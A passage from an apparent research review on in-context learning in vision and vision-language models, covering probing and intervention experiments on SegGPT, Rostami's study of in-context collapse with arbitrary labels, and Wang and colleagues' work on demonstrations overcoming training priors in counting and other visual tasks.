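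SegGPT could distinguish a face from a body regardless of which one the demonstration marked, so this result does not show that it encoded which one was requested. The researchers therefore kept both photographs the same and moved the mask from one part to another. They trained a single probe for all parts to estimate the probability that a region was the target. The estimate for a region rose by 0.184 on average when that region was requested, and by 0.302 in cases where the prediction had spread. The last layer therefore still contained information about the request when the output did not follow it. Some of the rise may reflect the output itself, since moving the mask may also have changed which regions SegGPT was about to colour white, and this would change the last layer too.

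An intervention on 200 of these cases tested whether the features of the unwanted region affect the output. For each token on the rest of the object, the researchers moved its state z a quarter of the way towards the average state μ of the surrounding scene:

z ← 0.75 z + 0.25 μ

This raised the overlap with the correct mask from 0.205 to 0.606. Changes of the same size in random directions left it at 0.206, and strengthening the requested part's own tokens raised it only to 0.207. The error evidently depends on how SegGPT represents the rest of the object. But the researchers needed the correct masks to choose which tokens to change, so the result does not show that SegGPT could correct the error using its own record of the request.

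Changing the colours showed that SegGPT could also separate the regions in its output. In 56 photographs where the mask for a face had spread beyond it, the researchers replaced the demonstration's black background with purple. On average, 73% of the body then turned purple, while 87% of the surrounding scene stayed black, even though the demonstration made both purple. SegGPT seems to assign colours to the kinds of region it knows instead of applying the demonstrated rule to every pixel. At least 95% of the target pixels it treated as foreground had the demonstrated colour, whichever one the researchers chose. SegGPT can therefore take a new colour from a demonstration, but its training had prepared it for that kind of change.

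These experiments used probes and changes to the query's tokens, not task vectors, but they suggest a problem for patching experiments. A vector could specify "face only" and the model could still produce a mask of the whole person, so a failed patch would not show that the vector lacked the rule.

Wang and Li found a similar distinction in vision-language models when they sorted the errors on their odd-one-out problems. Sometimes the model named a shape when the demonstrations called for a colour, so it had not applied the right task. Other times it named the right kind of property but chose the wrong object. Both kinds of error were more common when the demonstrations were images. Only the first kind suggests that the task representation was missing or unused, but both lower overall accuracy equally.

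### Invented labels in vision-language models

Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, ran the first half of the test with invented names. The study covered 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters and three tasks, each with four classes of picture. One version of each task used the classes' ordinary names and the other used arbitrary words. Guessing would score 0.25 on both. These results are for everyday photographs, first with no demonstrations and then with the largest number in the main comparison (8 or 16):

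| Model | Ordinary names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.94 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.84 → 0.24 | 0.28 → 0.16 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.96 → 0.79 | 0.32 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.24 → 0.61 |

Only the two Qwen models with seven billion parameters clearly learned the arbitrary names. Most of the others stayed near chance, and many also got worse at the ordinary task, which Rostami calls in-context collapse. A single correct demonstration lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.43, and 83% of its answers then repeated the demonstration's label. SmolVLM-2B resisted collapse, with only a slight drop in accuracy on ordinary names, but it never learned the arbitrary ones.

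Four commercial models also learned the arbitrary names, scoring 0.50 to 0.89 with eight demonstrations. But one of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 0.88 to 0.12 on ordinary names with four demonstrations before partly recovering. That drop comes from a single run on at most 40 pictures. Formatting may explain some of it, because the commercial models tended to give long answers and Rostami told them to answer in one word only when testing arbitrary names.

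The second half of the test is to put the learned mapping into a vector. Rostami averaged the change that demonstrations made to the hidden state over several layers and added the result to a run without demonstrations. Accuracy on the arbitrary names was 0.29, close to chance. But the model, Qwen2-VL-2B, reached only 0.38 with the demonstrations themselves, so it had learned almost none of the mapping that the vector was supposed to capture. Qwen2-VL-7B had learned the names and would have been more informative, but Rostami reports the vector result only for the smaller model.

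Further training did help Qwen2-VL-2B. Rostami added a small set of weights and trained them on one task, giving simple shapes arbitrary names. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on arbitrary names rose from 0.34 to 0.71 for everyday photographs and from 0.18 to 0.60 for clothing, neither of which appeared in the added training. This worked when the new weights were in the early and middle layers and the part that connects the image encoder to the language model. When they were in the late layers, accuracy on the shapes fell to zero.

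Rostami takes this as evidence that collapse happens where the model combines images with their labels. However, the paper describes the training target in two different ways, as the arbitrary name and as the class's real name. If it was the real name, the late weights may simply have made the model give real names, which the test counts as wrong.

### Demonstrations that overcome a training prior

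When a vision-language model sees a peacock with three legs, it often answers that two are visible. The model might be unable to count the legs or might be relying on what it knows about birds. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested these explanations with demonstrations of other animals, some of which also had unusual numbers of legs. They ran similar tests on colour, shape, direction and spatial relations. The demonstrations had a balanced mix of answers, so a model could not do better by learning to favour one answer.

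| Change from 0 to 16 demonstrations | Pictures that contradict expectations | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of picture. The comparison is not quite even, because accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its maximum. Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by giving no demonstrations and blocking the image tokens that decoded to the expected answer or to the object behind it, such as "peacock". Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, more than when they blocked the same number of random tokens. The model could evidently count some of the legs without demonstrations.

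Wang and colleagues describe the effect of the demonstrations D on the answer A to a question Q about an image I as

P(A | I, Q, D) = Σₛ P(A | I, Q, s) P(s | I, Q, D)

Here s is a method of answering, such as counting or recalling the usual number. The demonstrations change how likely the model is to use each method, but not how well each method works. This is close to the probabilistic account of task vectors.

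For example, suppose counting gives the right answer 80% of the time, while recall is always right for ordinary animals and always wrong for edited ones. If demonstrations raise the weight on counting from 0.3 to 0.7, accuracy on edited animals rises from 24% to 56%. Accuracy on ordinary animals falls from 94% to 86%, because the model now uses the less reliable method more often. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in the real counting task. With 16 demonstrations, the two largest Qwen3-VL models gained about 30 points on edited animals and lost 6 to 7 on ordinary ones.

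The formula also implies that demonstrations should help little when every available method is poor. Wang and colleagues tested this with pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number to recall. Demonstrations did not reliably improve counting, and accuracy fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15.

### Can both results be right?

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they test different abilities. Counting legs and naming the colour in a picture are familiar tasks with ordinary answers. The gains on edited pictures therefore show that demonstrations can switch a model to a different familiar method, even against a strong expectation, but not that it can learn a new mapping, which Rostami's arbitrary names were meant to test.

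Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. All five model families that Wang and colleagues tested at around 30 billion parameters improved with demonstrations, whereas Rostami's open models had at most 11 billion. Wang and colleagues' smaller models had smaller and less consistent gains, and Qwen3-VL 8B lost 11.5 points when judging which way objects faced in unusual poses. But size doesn't explain all of the difference, because Rostami's 11-billion-parameter model collapsed and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not.

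Qwen2-VL-2B was found to copy the most recent label, which is a better-supported explanation of its errors than Rostami's view that collapse occurs when demonstrations conflict with what the model strongly expects. Rostami's explanation fits poorly because the labels in the collapse test were correct and so agreed with those expectations. Wang and colleagues also found the largest gains where the expectation was wrong.

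Wang and colleagues object to tests that attach arbitrary labels to familiar pictures. Once a model has recognised a cat, finding the cat's invented name in the demonstrations is a text problem, so failure is weak evidence about the model's vision. The same objection applies when a model succeeds. Qwen2-VL-7B may have learned the names much as a language model would. If so, a vector that held the names would show that a model can store a new text mapping for use on images. A test for a new visual rule would need labels that depend on a visual property for which the model has no existing category or word.
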